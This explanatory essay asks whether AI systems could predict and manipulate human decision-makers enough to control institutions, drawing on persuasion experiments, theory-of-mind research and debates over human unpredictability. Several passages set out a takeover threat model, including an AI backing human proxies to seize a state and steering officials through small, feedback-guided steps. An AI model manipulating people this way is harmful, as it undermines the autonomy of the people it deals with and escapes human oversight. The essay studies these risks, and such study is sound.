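# Can AI systems predict and manipulate human decision-makers? Evidence from theory-of-mind and persuasion research

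## What it would mean to predict, persuade or manipulate a decision-maker

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can hold a conversation, argue a case and adapt the argument to the listener. For several years, psychologists and computer scientists have measured how well these systems predict people's behavior and how much they can change it. Their results are relevant to a dispute over whether an AI system could gain control of a government, court or company by influencing the people who run it.

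One side argues that it could not:

1. To control an institution, an AI system would have to steer the people who decide for it.
2. To steer those people, it would have to predict how they will respond.
3. Human behaviour is too complex for anyone, or any machine, to predict well enough.
4. So AI cannot control human institutions.

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), Landgrebe and Smith argue on mathematical grounds that no model can predict a system as complex as the human brain. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are sceptical without claiming that prediction is impossible. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, starts from the idea that chance limits how accurate any forecast about human affairs can be, and that trained people are already close to that limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform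 trained people, especially those working in teams, at forecasting elections and similar events or at persuading people to act against their own interest.

The other side argues:

1. Whoever knows what decision-makers believe and want, and speaks to them persuasively enough, can steer them.
2. AI systems model minds and persuade better than people do, or soon will.
3. So AI can steer whoever decides, and through them the institution.

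Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in October 2023 that he expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion" long before it surpassed people in general intelligence, in a post reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*. *Slightly Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that because Lenin and Bonaparte took over states, a machine with at least their skill could do so through a proxy. It could back several ambitious people at once, drop those who fail and give more support to those who get ahead. The essay also includes a friend's objection that power resembles an efficient market and that people, unlike software, adapt and push back when they notice a new trick.

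Both arguments assume that influencing an institution means influencing its people, and both are vague about how well an AI system would have to predict or persuade them. A system might be more persuasive than every human lobbyist and still fail with most officials, if human lobbyists also fail with most of them. It might also be very bad at predicting what any one official will do, yet still identify which of two letters would persuade more officials.

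### Prediction and theory of mind

Individual prediction means forecasting what one person will do, such as whether the head of planning in a mid-sized city will refuse an application for a new data centre. Aggregate prediction means forecasting what a group will do, such as that six in ten planners would refuse the application, or that a letter about jobs would persuade two more in every hundred to approve it. Skill at one does not guarantee skill at the other. For example, a motor insurer can predict fairly accurately how many of its drivers will crash next year but can hardly predict which ones.

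Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them to explain or predict behaviour. A planner's deputy uses it when he reasons that the planner will ask for a drainage study because she thinks the site floods and dreads another public inquiry. Psychologists often test for it with a false-belief task, which asks what a character with a mistaken belief will do. If engineers drained the site years ago but the planner never heard about it, the right answer is that she will still ask for the study.

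Planning theory of mind means using a causal model of someone's beliefs and desires to choose words or actions that will change them. The deputy uses it when he works out that the engineers' report will persuade her and that more talk of jobs will not. A system could do well on questions about a story character's false beliefs and still be poor at this, because choosing what to say to someone is a different task.

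### Persuasion, manipulation and their neighbours

In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) classify coercion, exploitation (taking unfair advantage of someone's circumstances) and persuasion as forms of influence. They define persuasion as any attempt to change what a person believes or does through communication that the person can, at least in theory, resist.

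Suppose a lobbyist for the data centre takes the planner to lunch. Anything he says to win her approval is persuasion. If he gives her a hydrologist's report and she has time to check it with her own engineers, he is using rational persuasion, which works through relevant facts and reasons the person can examine. If he dwells on her guilt over a factory that closed last year until she stops weighing the case, he is using manipulation, which works by bypassing or weakening her capacity to reason. This is manipulation even if everything he tells her is true. If he shows her a forged flood map, he is using deception, a special case of manipulation that works by planting a false belief.

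Coercion forcibly narrows her choices, as when the lobbyist threatens to publish her medical records unless she signs. Nudging changes how the choices are presented but leaves them all open. For example, the city's case software might show "approve" already ticked, but she could still untick it.

El-Sayed and colleagues call an AI system's output manipulative if it meets three conditions. It must be likely to shape, reinforce or change what the user believes, prefers or does. It must work by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information. It must also be likely to degrade the user's autonomy or decision-making. None of the conditions depends on what the system intends, so researchers can apply them without settling whether a language model has intentions.

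In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) build on this definition for their experiments at Google DeepMind, but their wording reintroduces intention by referring to "deliberately" circumventing the target's capacity to reason. They also distinguish the harm of the process from the harm of the outcome. Trying to manipulate a person wrongs her even when it fails, because it disregards her capacity to deliberate. The outcome harms her only if her beliefs or actions change in a way that goes against her interests. This distinction matters in law because, as they point out, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

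Other writers treat covertness as essential to manipulation. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for manipulative behaviour in chatbots, defines manipulation as a strategic and covert form of influence, and some philosophers call it simply hidden influence. El-Sayed and colleagues leave covertness out of their three conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Robert Noggle revised in March 2026, gives a good reason to leave it out. People call nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure manipulation even though they are usually obvious.

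Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason is also difficult. If it has to skip a person's reasoning entirely, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, hardly any everyday tactic qualifies. But if every non-rational influence counts, the definition includes graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking and a good suit at a job interview. Some philosophers therefore define manipulation as trickery, but that leaves out nagging. Others define it as pressure short of coercion, which includes nagging but not the forged map. A minority think no definition will ever cover all the cases.

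Philosophers also disagree about whether nudges are manipulative. One example is a surgeon who deliberately cites a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% fatality rate. Some evidence suggests that patients accept an operation more readily when they hear the survival rate. Defenders of nudging argue that the surgeon has to phrase it one way or the other. The encyclopedia counters that passengers on a packed train can't avoid bumping into each other either, but that doesn't entitle anyone to shove a rival out of the door. The same difficulty arises for any chatbot that briefs an official, since it must put some facts first and leave others out.

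El-Sayed and colleagues concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite sound medical research and shame the client's body in the same session. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also calls the distinction contentious. A measured change of belief in an experiment therefore does not show how the change came about. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" for this reason, because facts may have contributed to the effect along with manipulative techniques.

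### Four abilities that come apart

Writers on both sides conflate predicting a person, understanding why she acts, changing her mind once, and controlling what she does over time. In ordinary life, different people often have these abilities. A clerk who has tallied the planner's decisions can predict, without knowing why, that she will refuse any application that lacks a noise survey. Her husband knows why she distrusts developers but can't predict how she will vote on a particular application. A stranger at a public hearing may change her mind with one fact about groundwater, without having predicted how she would respond.

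None of these people controls her. Control would mean steering her repeatedly, including on decisions nobody has yet thought of, despite rival advisers, journalists and her own second thoughts. It would also require continued access to her. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, by which they mean the ability to modify one's environment, and argue that people can stop a very capable system from acquiring much power.

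However, control may require less foresight than sceptics assume. A thermostat keeps a room warm without forecasting the weather, because it measures the temperature and corrects it. El-Sayed and colleagues note that an AI system can similarly adjust its approach to each reply in a conversation, and over a long acquaintance can move a person in steps too small to notice. To do this, the system needs only a rough guess about the next step and a reliable signal of whether the last one worked. An official's stated opinion may provide that signal within minutes, whereas her decisions may take months to appear.

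### How researchers measure influence

To find out whether a message changes minds, researchers need to know what people would have thought without it. They randomly assign participants to talk to the AI system (the treated group) or not (the control group). With enough people, random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, so a later difference between them reflects the treatment. The measured effect also depends on what the control group does. Akbulut and colleagues had theirs turn over cards containing one-sided arguments, so their comparison measures what conversation adds to one-sided text. The same chatbot would probably have looked more persuasive against a control group that read nothing.

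Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, sample size and methods of analysis before collecting the data, so that researchers cannot quietly pick the most flattering result afterwards. For example, in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) ran a pilot, registered their plan, and then excluded 16 of 320 participants under rules they had fixed in advance.

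Most of this research consists of survey experiments, in which recruited participants receive the treatment in a questionnaire. Field experiments, which randomise people in the setting where they ordinarily act, are rarer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives reasons to expect smaller effects outside the laboratory: a persuader has to reach people first, being wrong has worse consequences for them, and they hear competing views. Narayanan and Kapoor add that in many tests participants only state a belief or, at most, give up a £20 bonus to charity. Such tests provide little evidence about whether AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

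Researchers report effects in two main units. An effect in percentage points (pp) is the difference between the treated and control groups, either on a scale from 0 to 100 or in the share of people who do something. An effect in standard deviations (SD) is that difference divided by the typical spread of answers, which makes a study that used a 0 to 100 slider comparable with one that used a seven-point scale. If mean agreement with building the data centre is 40 in the control group and 50 in the treated group, and answers typically spread 25 points around the mean, the effect is 10 pp, or 10 ÷ 25 = 0.4 SD.

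It is tempting to read this as one person in ten changing sides. The averages do not show that. Take 100 people in each group, and count anyone above 50 as a supporter:

| Group | Answers | Mean | Supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 50 people at 15, 50 at 65 | 40 | 50 |
| Treated, if everyone warms a little | 50 people at 25, 50 at 75 | 50 | 50 |
| Treated, if some people cross over | 30 people at 15, 70 at 65 | 50 | 70 |

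Both treated groups show the same effect of 10 points, or 0.4 SD, even though nobody changed sides in one group and one person in five did in the other. A 10-percentage-point effect means that one more person in ten acted only when the outcome is itself a share, such as 40% of the control group signing a petition and 50% of the treated group. Even then it is a net figure, because for every 100 people treated, 15 may have been persuaded to sign while 5 who would have signed were put off.

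Some studies report an odds ratio instead. In the petition case, the odds of signing rise from 40:60 to 50:50, a ratio of 1.5, although the number of signatures rises by only a quarter.

Wu and colleagues measured both kinds of change. Their 304 participants rated a belief on a slider from 0 to 100 before and after reading an AI response. In 21.0% of cases, people crossed the midpoint to the AI's side. In another 37.7%, they moved towards the AI's position without changing sides, either strengthening a view they shared with it or weakening one they did not. In 19.3%, they moved away from the AI's position, partly because some had misread which side it was on. The study compared versions of the AI's message with one another but had no group that read no message, so it cannot show how much of the change the messages caused.

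When an official has to answer yes or no, her starting point matters as much as the size of the shift. A ten-point shift would change the planner's decision if she started at 45, but not if she started at 20.

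## Arguments that human behaviour cannot be predicted in principle

Sceptics who doubt that AI could control institutions need the premise that human behaviour is too complex to predict. Some philosophers defend it by arguing that mathematics cannot model a brain or a society. Others point out that people, unlike planets, can react to predictions about themselves. Even if one of these arguments succeeds, the sceptic must still show that nobody can steer people whose behaviour is unpredictable.

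### Landgrebe and Smith's argument from complexity

Landgrebe and Smith set out to show that no computer will ever have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning intelligence at least comparable to a human being's. In outline, they argue:

1. The only way to build an AGI is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
2. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
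3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
5. So AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith then apply this argument to the fear of an AI takeover. They argue that a machine that set off runaway growth in machine intelligence would need people's help, at least early on, and so would have to persuade them. They hold that only an AGI could achieve goals that complex. Their reassurance therefore depends on two separate claims. The first is that nobody can model a brain, and the second is that nothing less than a human-level mind could persuade people to give enough help. Persuasion experiments with chatbots bear on the second claim whether or not the first is true.

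By a complex system they mean something more specific than a complicated one. The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, lists the seven features they describe:

1. Complex systems evolve. Parts come and go, boundaries shift, and parts begin to interact in new ways.
2. How the parts interact depends on what they are. Mass and velocity are enough to chart a simple mechanical system, but the proteins in a cell do different jobs and can change jobs.
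3. Several of the basic physical forces act at once, which Landgrebe and Smith call force overlay.
4. They are non-ergodic, which means roughly that averages do not reveal the path the system will take.
5. They are driven. An outside source of energy, such as food for an animal, keeps them from settling into equilibrium.
6. They depend on context, because the border between the system and its surroundings keeps changing.
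7. They are chaotic. Tiny differences at the start can grow into large ones.

Landgrebe and Smith count human societies and languages as complex systems too. Simon doubts that the brain has every feature on the list, since neuroscientists still debate how chaotic a healthy brain is.

Chaos limits long-range predictions much more than short-range ones. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. A forecast for tomorrow may therefore be excellent even though no realistic improvement in measurement would make a forecast for next year accurate.

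In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, the latest statement of their argument, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) base most of their formal case on non-ergodicity. They illustrate it with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. After two rounds, a player who began with £100 has £225, £90, £90 or £36, all equally likely. The mean is £110.25, so the group's wealth is growing by 5% a round, yet three players in four have lost money. Over many rounds almost everyone's wealth shrinks by about 5% a round, since the square root of 1.5 × 0.6 is about 0.95. The group's average growth therefore gives the wrong prediction for a typical player.

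A machine learning program searches for the model with the smallest average error on past cases. That average is a reliable guide to the model's error on new cases only if the past and new cases come from the same distribution (the same underlying pattern of probabilities). Landgrebe and Smith argue that human beings and their surroundings never meet this condition, so a model's success on past data does not guarantee any success on new cases.

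The gamble does not establish that. Its rules never change, so a program that had learned the two multipliers from old rounds would predict the next round as well as anyone could. A gap between the group's average and the individual's path does not make this knowledge unreliable, but a change in the rules would. Landgrebe and Smith warn that real complex systems lack the regularity of this simple example, and the rules of human affairs do sometimes change, as when a flood makes a lenient planner strict. Predictions are then not guaranteed to hold, but they may still be partly accurate, and researchers can measure how accurate they remain.

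### What counts as a good enough model

Landgrebe and Smith concede that scientists can model complex systems to some extent, but they argue that no model of such a system can be both "synoptic" and "adequate". Simon (2024) quotes the definitions from their book in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*. A synoptic model is one that engineers can use to build a system or a component of it, or to emulate its behaviour. A model is adequate for a set of requirements if what engineers build with it meets all of them. An adequate model can be almost exact, or it can be approximate if its errors do not affect whether those requirements are met.

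On this definition, a model can only be adequate for a particular purpose. A program that emulates the head of planning from the last section might have to write the emails she will send next year. A program that helps a lobbyist choose between a letter about jobs and a letter about drainage only has to pick the better letter more often than the lobbyist would. Proof that the first program is impossible would not be evidence that the second is.

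Landgrebe and Smith give a short argument and a long one for the claim that adequate, synoptic models of complex systems cannot exist. In the short one, they argue that every program combines a few basic computable functions, so it always models a "logic system", meaning one whose behaviour can be predicted with equations and rules of logic, even when engineers use it to approximate something complex. Simon replies that they confuse the machine with what its program represents. A desktop computer is predictable, but it can run Conway's Game of Life, in which a few rules for switching squares on and off produce patterns that nobody can foresee without running the program. Landgrebe and Smith answer that such programs only mimic some of the output of a complex system, but a forecast only needs to mimic the relevant output.

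In their long argument, they survey known mathematical methods and argue that each cannot handle one or more of the seven features. Simon finds this more convincing and largely grants it for the sake of argument. He adds that approximations often work better than the theory suggests. The equations for three or more bodies attracting one another through gravity have no general exact solution, yet NASA steered a spacecraft into an asteroid 160 metres wide and seven million miles away, and changed the asteroid's course.

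In an earlier exchange, *Why machines do not understand* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2023) compared the best possible computer emulation of the mind to a weather forecast, which partially emulates the weather. This is a large concession, because a partial emulation can still be useful. A farmer can plan a harvest with a weather forecast, and a persuader may need no better forecast of an official's behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith now describe large language models as partial models of this kind, computable and mostly right about syntax, and insist only that the total behaviour of a brain cannot be modelled.

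Landgrebe and Smith earlier set a lower limit on what machines could do. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), they argued that for mathematical reasons nobody could program a machine to master human dialogue "in its full generality", and that machine learning could not be extended to cope with it. Chatbots now hold long conversations about almost anything, though Landgrebe and Smith can still maintain that this falls short of full generality. But if a machine can argue a case to an official over several weeks without full generality, then this limit does not protect the official.

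### Rough models, copies and proofs

Simon also examines an argument he finds mainly in Landgrebe and Smith's earlier work. According to this argument, people cope with storms, markets and other people, even though no one can adequately model any of them. If brains were computers, they could cope only by modelling these things. The conclusion is that brains are not computers and that computers will not cope as people do.

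Simon answers that the argument fails on either meaning of "cope". If coping means handling a hurricane as well as someone with a perfect model of it could, people do not cope. If it means getting by, rough models are enough, and computer models are among the best tools people have for getting by in hurricanes. The same applies to the social world. In his longer critique, Simon points out that most investors fail to beat the market and that even election winners are generally muddling along. The two authors accept that the argument Simon criticises is flawed but deny making it in their book.

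Simon's other objection is that modelling a type of thing does not require modelling a particular instance of it. Nobody can build a model of a particular hurricane that predicts to the minute when it will reach land, but meteorologists can build model hurricanes that behave as hurricanes generally do. He argues that an AGI would likewise have to be an instance of human-level intelligence, but not a copy of any particular person.

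This may be enough to defend the possibility of AGI, but it helps much less with predicting one official. A model of people in general helps predict aggregate behaviour, but predicting what the planner will do next Tuesday requires a model of her. Simon grants that such a model has limits, at least when a person faces a hard choice between competing options with little information. Many official decisions are routine, such as the planner's refusals of applications without a noise survey. The limit applies most to close decisions, where a persuader also has most to gain.

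In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, the computer scientist William Rapaport (2023) disputes Landgrebe and Smith's use of the word "impossible". They distinguish what today's technology cannot do, what the laws of physics forbid, and what mathematics rules out, and they say they mean mainly the last. Their example is the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, because assuming that such a program exists leads to a contradiction. Rapaport finds no such proof in their book, only a survey of existing methods and an appeal to Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, whom they cite as having ruled out the necessary revolution in mathematics. He likens their case to an argument that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough, and concludes that they have shown at most a practical impossibility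 with current techniques.

Rapaport also asks why an AGI would need predictions that people manage without. Human drivers are not perfectly safe, and a self-driving car would be worth having if it caused fewer serious accidents than they do. He adds, using an example from the physicist Frank Wilczek, that a balloonist does not apply the laws of mechanics to each atom of gas in the balloon. Most of that information would only get in the way. Someone predicting the planner can likewise ignore her neurons and look at her past decisions, her stated reasons and the rules she works under.

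The two authors reply that they never asked for perfect emulation. They argue that mathematics can describe only regularities, and that intelligent behaviour in a new situation is not regular, so nobody knows how to emulate it at any level of exactness. This is hard to reconcile with weather forecasting, which is useful even though it is inexact. If the mind is regular enough to be partly emulated, then some level of exactness is possible, and the dispute is about how much.

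Landgrebe and Smith have a better answer to an objection from physics. The physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. If he is right, and a brain is such a system, then a computer could in principle simulate a brain. In the second edition of their book (2025), Landgrebe and Smith reply that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture that modern physics does not support. They add that a simulation would have to start from the exact state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody can measure. Even a perfect copy of a planner's brain would not predict events outside it, so it could not show what she will decide after a phone call next week unless the predictor also knew what the caller would say.

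### People who defy predictions

In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), the philosopher Michael Scriven gave an argument about an agent who wants above all to avoid being predictable. The argument does not depend on human behaviour being complex. Suppose a journalist prints a prediction that a planner will refuse a data centre, and the planner cares more about proving him wrong than about the data centre. She will approve it. She would have refused it if he had predicted approval, so either prediction will be false once he prints it, however much he knows about her.

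If the journalist keeps his prediction secret, for example by sealing it in an envelope, the planner cannot deliberately defy it, so the prediction can be right.

Scriven's agent poses a harder problem for the predictor because he does not need to be told the prediction. He has the same data and laws of behaviour as the predictor, and enough computing power to reproduce its calculation, so he works out what it will conclude and does something else. The philosopher David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied a year later in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*. They explain that Scriven meant his result to hold even in a deterministic world and even for a predictor with no limits on data or calculation.

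Lewis and Richardson object that Scriven's proof assumes, without stating it, that the predictor and the agent can both finish their calculations. The predictor has to work through the agent's reasoning to predict him, and the agent has to work through the predictor's reasoning to defy him, so each task grows with the other. If each must do at least one step more than the other to finish, then against an agent who does 1,000 steps the predictor needs 1,001, but then the agent needs 1,002, so they can't both finish. If the predictor has more computing power, his secret prediction can be correct. If the agent has more, the predictor may never complete a prediction. Scriven's proof needs a case in which both finish, and Lewis and Richardson see no reason to accept that one exists.

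An official dealing with an AI system is rarely in the position of Scriven's agent. She does not have the system's data or computing power, so she cannot reproduce a forecast that its operator keeps private. She can defy the forecast if it leaks or if the system's behaviour reveals it.

Even a very simple machine can also defy predictions. Suppose a box flashes a red light when someone announces "green" and a green light when someone announces "red". Every prediction announced to the box will be false, but a bystander who hears the announcement can predict the light every time. Defiance therefore limits what a predictor can truthfully tell the agent, but leaves open how much anyone else can know about what the agent will do.

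### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Public forecasts pose a milder version of the same problem. A published poll may draw voters to the leading candidate (a bandwagon effect) or to the one behind (an underdog effect), and either would make the poll wrong. But a forecaster who knows how people will react can often publish a forecast that allows for the reaction and comes true. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved this in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), as did Herbert Simon in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* (1954).

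Suppose a pollster's published forecast p of a candidate's vote share changes the true share to 0.30 + 0.5p. If the pollster publishes 0.50, the candidate gets 0.55, and the forecast is wrong. A correct forecast has to satisfy p = 0.30 + 0.5p, so p = 0.60. If the pollster publishes 0.60, voters still react to the forecast, and the candidate gets 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.60.

A correct forecast exists whenever the reaction to forecasts is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast makes only a small change in the result. Because a candidate's vote share must lie between 0 and 1, the result minus the forecast is at least zero when the forecast is 0 and at most zero when the forecast is 1. Continuity then ensures that the difference is exactly zero at some forecast from 0 to 1, and that forecast is correct. For elections with several candidates, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem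 gives the same conclusion.

If the reaction jumps, there may be no such point. Suppose a candidate's supporters grow complacent when the published forecast is 0.50 or more, so that she gets 0.45, but vote in large numbers when it is below 0.50, so that she gets 0.55. No published forecast then comes true, although the pollster can keep the error to five percentage points by publishing 0.50. Scriven's agent is the extreme case, because he has only two options, with nothing in between, and always chooses the one that was not predicted.

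The theorem shows that a correct public forecast exists but gives no method for finding it, and a pollster who misjudges the reaction will publish the wrong number. There may also be several correct forecasts. If a forecast of 5% withdrawals would lead depositors to withdraw 5%, and a forecast of 90% would lead them to withdraw 90%, either forecast would be correct if published. A forecaster whom depositors trust could then use their reactions to decide whether the bank survives, by choosing which forecast to publish.

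### From unpredictable to uncontrollable

The box with two lights is a counterexample to the sceptic's last step. Nobody can announce a correct prediction to it, yet anyone can make it show red by saying "green". A person who reliably does the opposite of what she hears is as easy to control as an obedient one. Conversely, astronomers can predict eclipses to the second but cannot change them.

Some readers of Landgrebe and Smith reject the same step on other grounds. In *Computers will not acquire general intelligence*, the philosopher Ragnar Fjelland (2024) accepts that AGI is impossible but argues that machines could still rule the world, because technology's effects on people matter as much as its capabilities. An anonymous reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) suggests that unthinking algorithms already steer much of what people perceive through social media. Neither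 measures how strong this influence is, but both are right that an algorithm can influence people without resembling a mind.

A system can steer towards a goal by predicting which action will achieve it, or it can use feedback, which means acting, measuring how far off the goal is, and acting again to close the gap. Thermostats use feedback, and so does the Watt governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine. As the engine speeds up, two spinning balls swing outward and close the steam valve; as it slows, they drop and open it. The governor does not forecast the load on the engine. Simon notes that philosophers who deny that the mind is a computer use the governor as a model of how minds engage with the world, although by Landgrebe and Smith's own definition it is a predictable "logic system". If people manage in an unpredictable world through this kind of continuous adjustment, as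 those philosophers believe, then machines can use the same method.

Feedback can keep a system near a target even when nobody can predict the system's next change. For example, if a room's temperature moves one degree up or down at random every hour, after 100 hours it will typically be about ten degrees from where it started, because the typical distance grows with the square root of the number of steps. A thermostat that corrects the difference every hour keeps the room within one degree of the target throughout.

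The pollster could use the same method without knowing the formula for the voters' reaction. Suppose she publishes 0.50 and the result is 0.55. If she publishes 0.55 at the next, similar election, the result is 0.575. If she then publishes 0.575 at the one after that, the result is 0.5875. Each round halves the distance between her forecast and 0.60.

A persuader in conversation can do something similar. The lobbyist for the data centre begins by talking about jobs, and the planner replies that the site floods. He did not foresee this objection, but he can now drop the subject of jobs and produce the drainage report. If she then asks who paid for the report, he can offer to fund one by an engineer of her choice. He still has to predict how she will take his next remark, but feedback lets him replace one long forecast with many short ones, which are less affected by chaos.

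For this to work, the persuader needs continued access to the planner and a reliable signal of whether she will sign, and her friendly tone is a poor guide to that. He also has to know, or find out by trying, which way each move pushes her, because a correction in the wrong direction takes her further from the decision he wants. However good his feedback is, his moves must also be strong enough to outweigh the other influences on her.

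Delayed feedback can stop a well-designed control system from working. Suppose a machine heats or cools a room every hour by exactly the gap between its thermometer reading and a target of 20°C. If the room starts at 24°C and the reading is up to date, the room reaches 20°C in one hour and stays there. If the reading is an hour late, the hourly temperatures go 24, 20, 16, 16, 20, 24, 24, 20 and keep repeating that cycle, because the machine corrects errors that have already gone. The machine can avoid these swings by correcting only a quarter of the gap each time, but the room then takes five hours to get within half a degree of the target. A persuader who learns the results of his efforts months later, when a committee votes, has to be similarly cautious and may get only a few corrections a year. Routing decisions through committees, reviews and appeals lengthens the delay.

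A persuader cannot correct a mistake after an irreversible move. If the lobbyist hints at a bribe and the planner reports him, he cannot use what he has learned from her reaction, at least not on her. Some decisions are also made only once, such as whether to launch a military strike. The persuader then has to succeed on the first attempt, so the sceptic's doubts about prediction largely apply again. He can reduce the risk by practising on other people first, but only to the extent that they resemble the person he wants to persuade.

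Unlike rooms, people also adapt. Landgrebe and Smith cite the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. They use it to explain why AI systems' scores on standard tests can mislead, but it is a more direct objection to the claim that people can be steered than any of the seven features of complexity. Once the planner notices that the lobbyist always has a report ready for her latest objection, she may stop believing his reports. She may also start saying she is persuaded just to end the meeting, and he will keep repeating whatever seemed to persuade her. A persuader who keeps watching her can adapt in turn, as long as her real opinion still shows in something he can observe.

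## How accurately AI predicts what people do

Forecasts of what people do may be partly right even if the argument from complexity is correct and nobody can model a brain. Their accuracy depends partly on how consistent people are, since people do not always give the same answer twice. If a head of planning tells a survey that she favours a new bypass and two weeks later that she opposes it, no forecast based on her settled character can match both answers.

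### Scoring forecasts against people's own consistency

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, allowed for this inconsistency. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours about their lives and opinions. To simulate each participant, the researchers gave a language model the whole transcript and told it to answer as that person would. The simulations and the participants answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour, and the participants answered them again two weeks later.

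Across 177 questions, the simulations matched 68.85% of the participants' answers, or about 122 per person. When the participants answered the questions again, they matched 81.25% of their own earlier answers, or about 144. Dividing the first percentage by the second gives a normalised accuracy of 0.85.

The score of 0.85 is the simulations' 68.85% match rate divided by participants' 81.25% consistency with their own answers, not the share of answers the simulations got right. Random guessing would match 27.03% of answers and score 0.33. If only the improvement over random guessing counts, the simulations covered 77% of the distance to the participants' own consistency, since (68.85 − 27.03) ÷ (81.25 − 27.03) = 0.77. Simulations given only a participant's age, gender, race and political ideology already scored 0.71 on the original measure.

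A person's consistency is a useful yardstick for a forecaster's accuracy, but the accuracy can exceed it. Suppose the planner answers a question "yes" four times in five, at random. Two of her answers agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, but a forecaster who always predicts "yes" is right 80% of the time. His normalised accuracy would be 0.80 ÷ 0.68, or about 1.18.

Park and colleagues have since repeated the analysis with a much newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It matched 69.4% of participants' answers using the interview alone, hardly more than before, and adding their answers to other survey questions raised this by about three points. When the researchers deleted 80% of each interview at random, accuracy fell only to 67.1%, so about 24 minutes of interview predicted answers nearly as well as two hours. The interviews stated the answer to roughly one in ten questions and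 gave grounds for inferring it for another four in ten.

The participants also played five games for real money, in which they chose, for example, how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the new simulations missed the participants' choices by 0.27 to 0.29 on average. Predicting the group's average choice for everybody would have missed by 0.28, and the participants' own second choices differed from their first by 0.21. The interviews and surveys did not improve predictions of these choices, partly because the simulated players focused more on earning money than the real ones did. A forecaster who knows an official's opinions about fairness well may still not know what she will do when acting fairly goes against her interests.

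### Centaur and its critics

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained Centaur, a version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1, on what people did in experiments instead of what they said in interviews. The data came from 160 psychology experiments in which more than 60,000 participants made 10.7 million choices. The researchers wrote out each participant's session as text. In one experiment, the text describes a small white triangle, records which of two keys the participant pressed to classify it, gives the correct category and moves on to the next shape. Centaur learned to predict each choice from the text before it. Training adjusted the model to give the participant's actual choice a higher probability, without regard to how well it predicted the rest of the text.

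The published version, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), presents Centaur as a step towards a single theory of the mind. Existing theories are narrower. Prospect theory, for example, describes how people choose between gambles but not how they learn or plan. Centaur outperformed models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks at predicting the choices of people who were not in its training data. It could also predict choices in some new tasks.

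Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, retrained Centaur and scored it by the probability it gave to the choices people made. The average score, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.524, which corresponds to a typical probability of 59% (e^−0.524). Guessing at random between two options would give 50%, though some tasks offered more than two.

Oh and Gobet also trained fourteen smaller models on the same data. A model less than a hundredth of Centaur's size could match it, and each doubling of the data brought a smaller gain than the last. One would expect this if most of the remaining error came from randomness in people's choices, although they acknowledge that the training method may be the real limit. On eighteen experiments outside the training data, only three of the fourteen models did better than the best language model that had not been trained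 on this data.

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues criticize Centaur in *Centaur: A model without a theory*. In their tests, Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, where people typically manage about seven, and could simulate a response time of one millisecond, according to a press report quoted in ArnoldIT's *the human mind in software it is alive* (2025). Bowers concludes that nobody can trust the model beyond its training data. He adds that it explains nothing about the mind, since two clocks can show the same time using different mechanisms.

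Other critics suspected that Centaur did well just by continuing the pattern of a participant's earlier choices, since people tend to repeat themselves. Two research teams found that much of its accuracy survived when they removed the task instructions or everything except those choices. Oh and Gobet tested this more widely and found that their models do use the content of the experiment. When they blanked out what participants had seen and the feedback they had received, the models lost 75.7% of what training had added and fell below chance.

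Another objection is that a good fit is not an explanation. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is on the way to a model of behaviour without cognition, and that it would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, including data no human produced. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that a test of outputs alone cannot distinguish a system that thinks from one that does not. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, distinguishes between predicting a choice, giving a plausible reason for it and identifying what produced it. A model could do the first two by using correlations to predict the choice and then generating a plausible reason for it.

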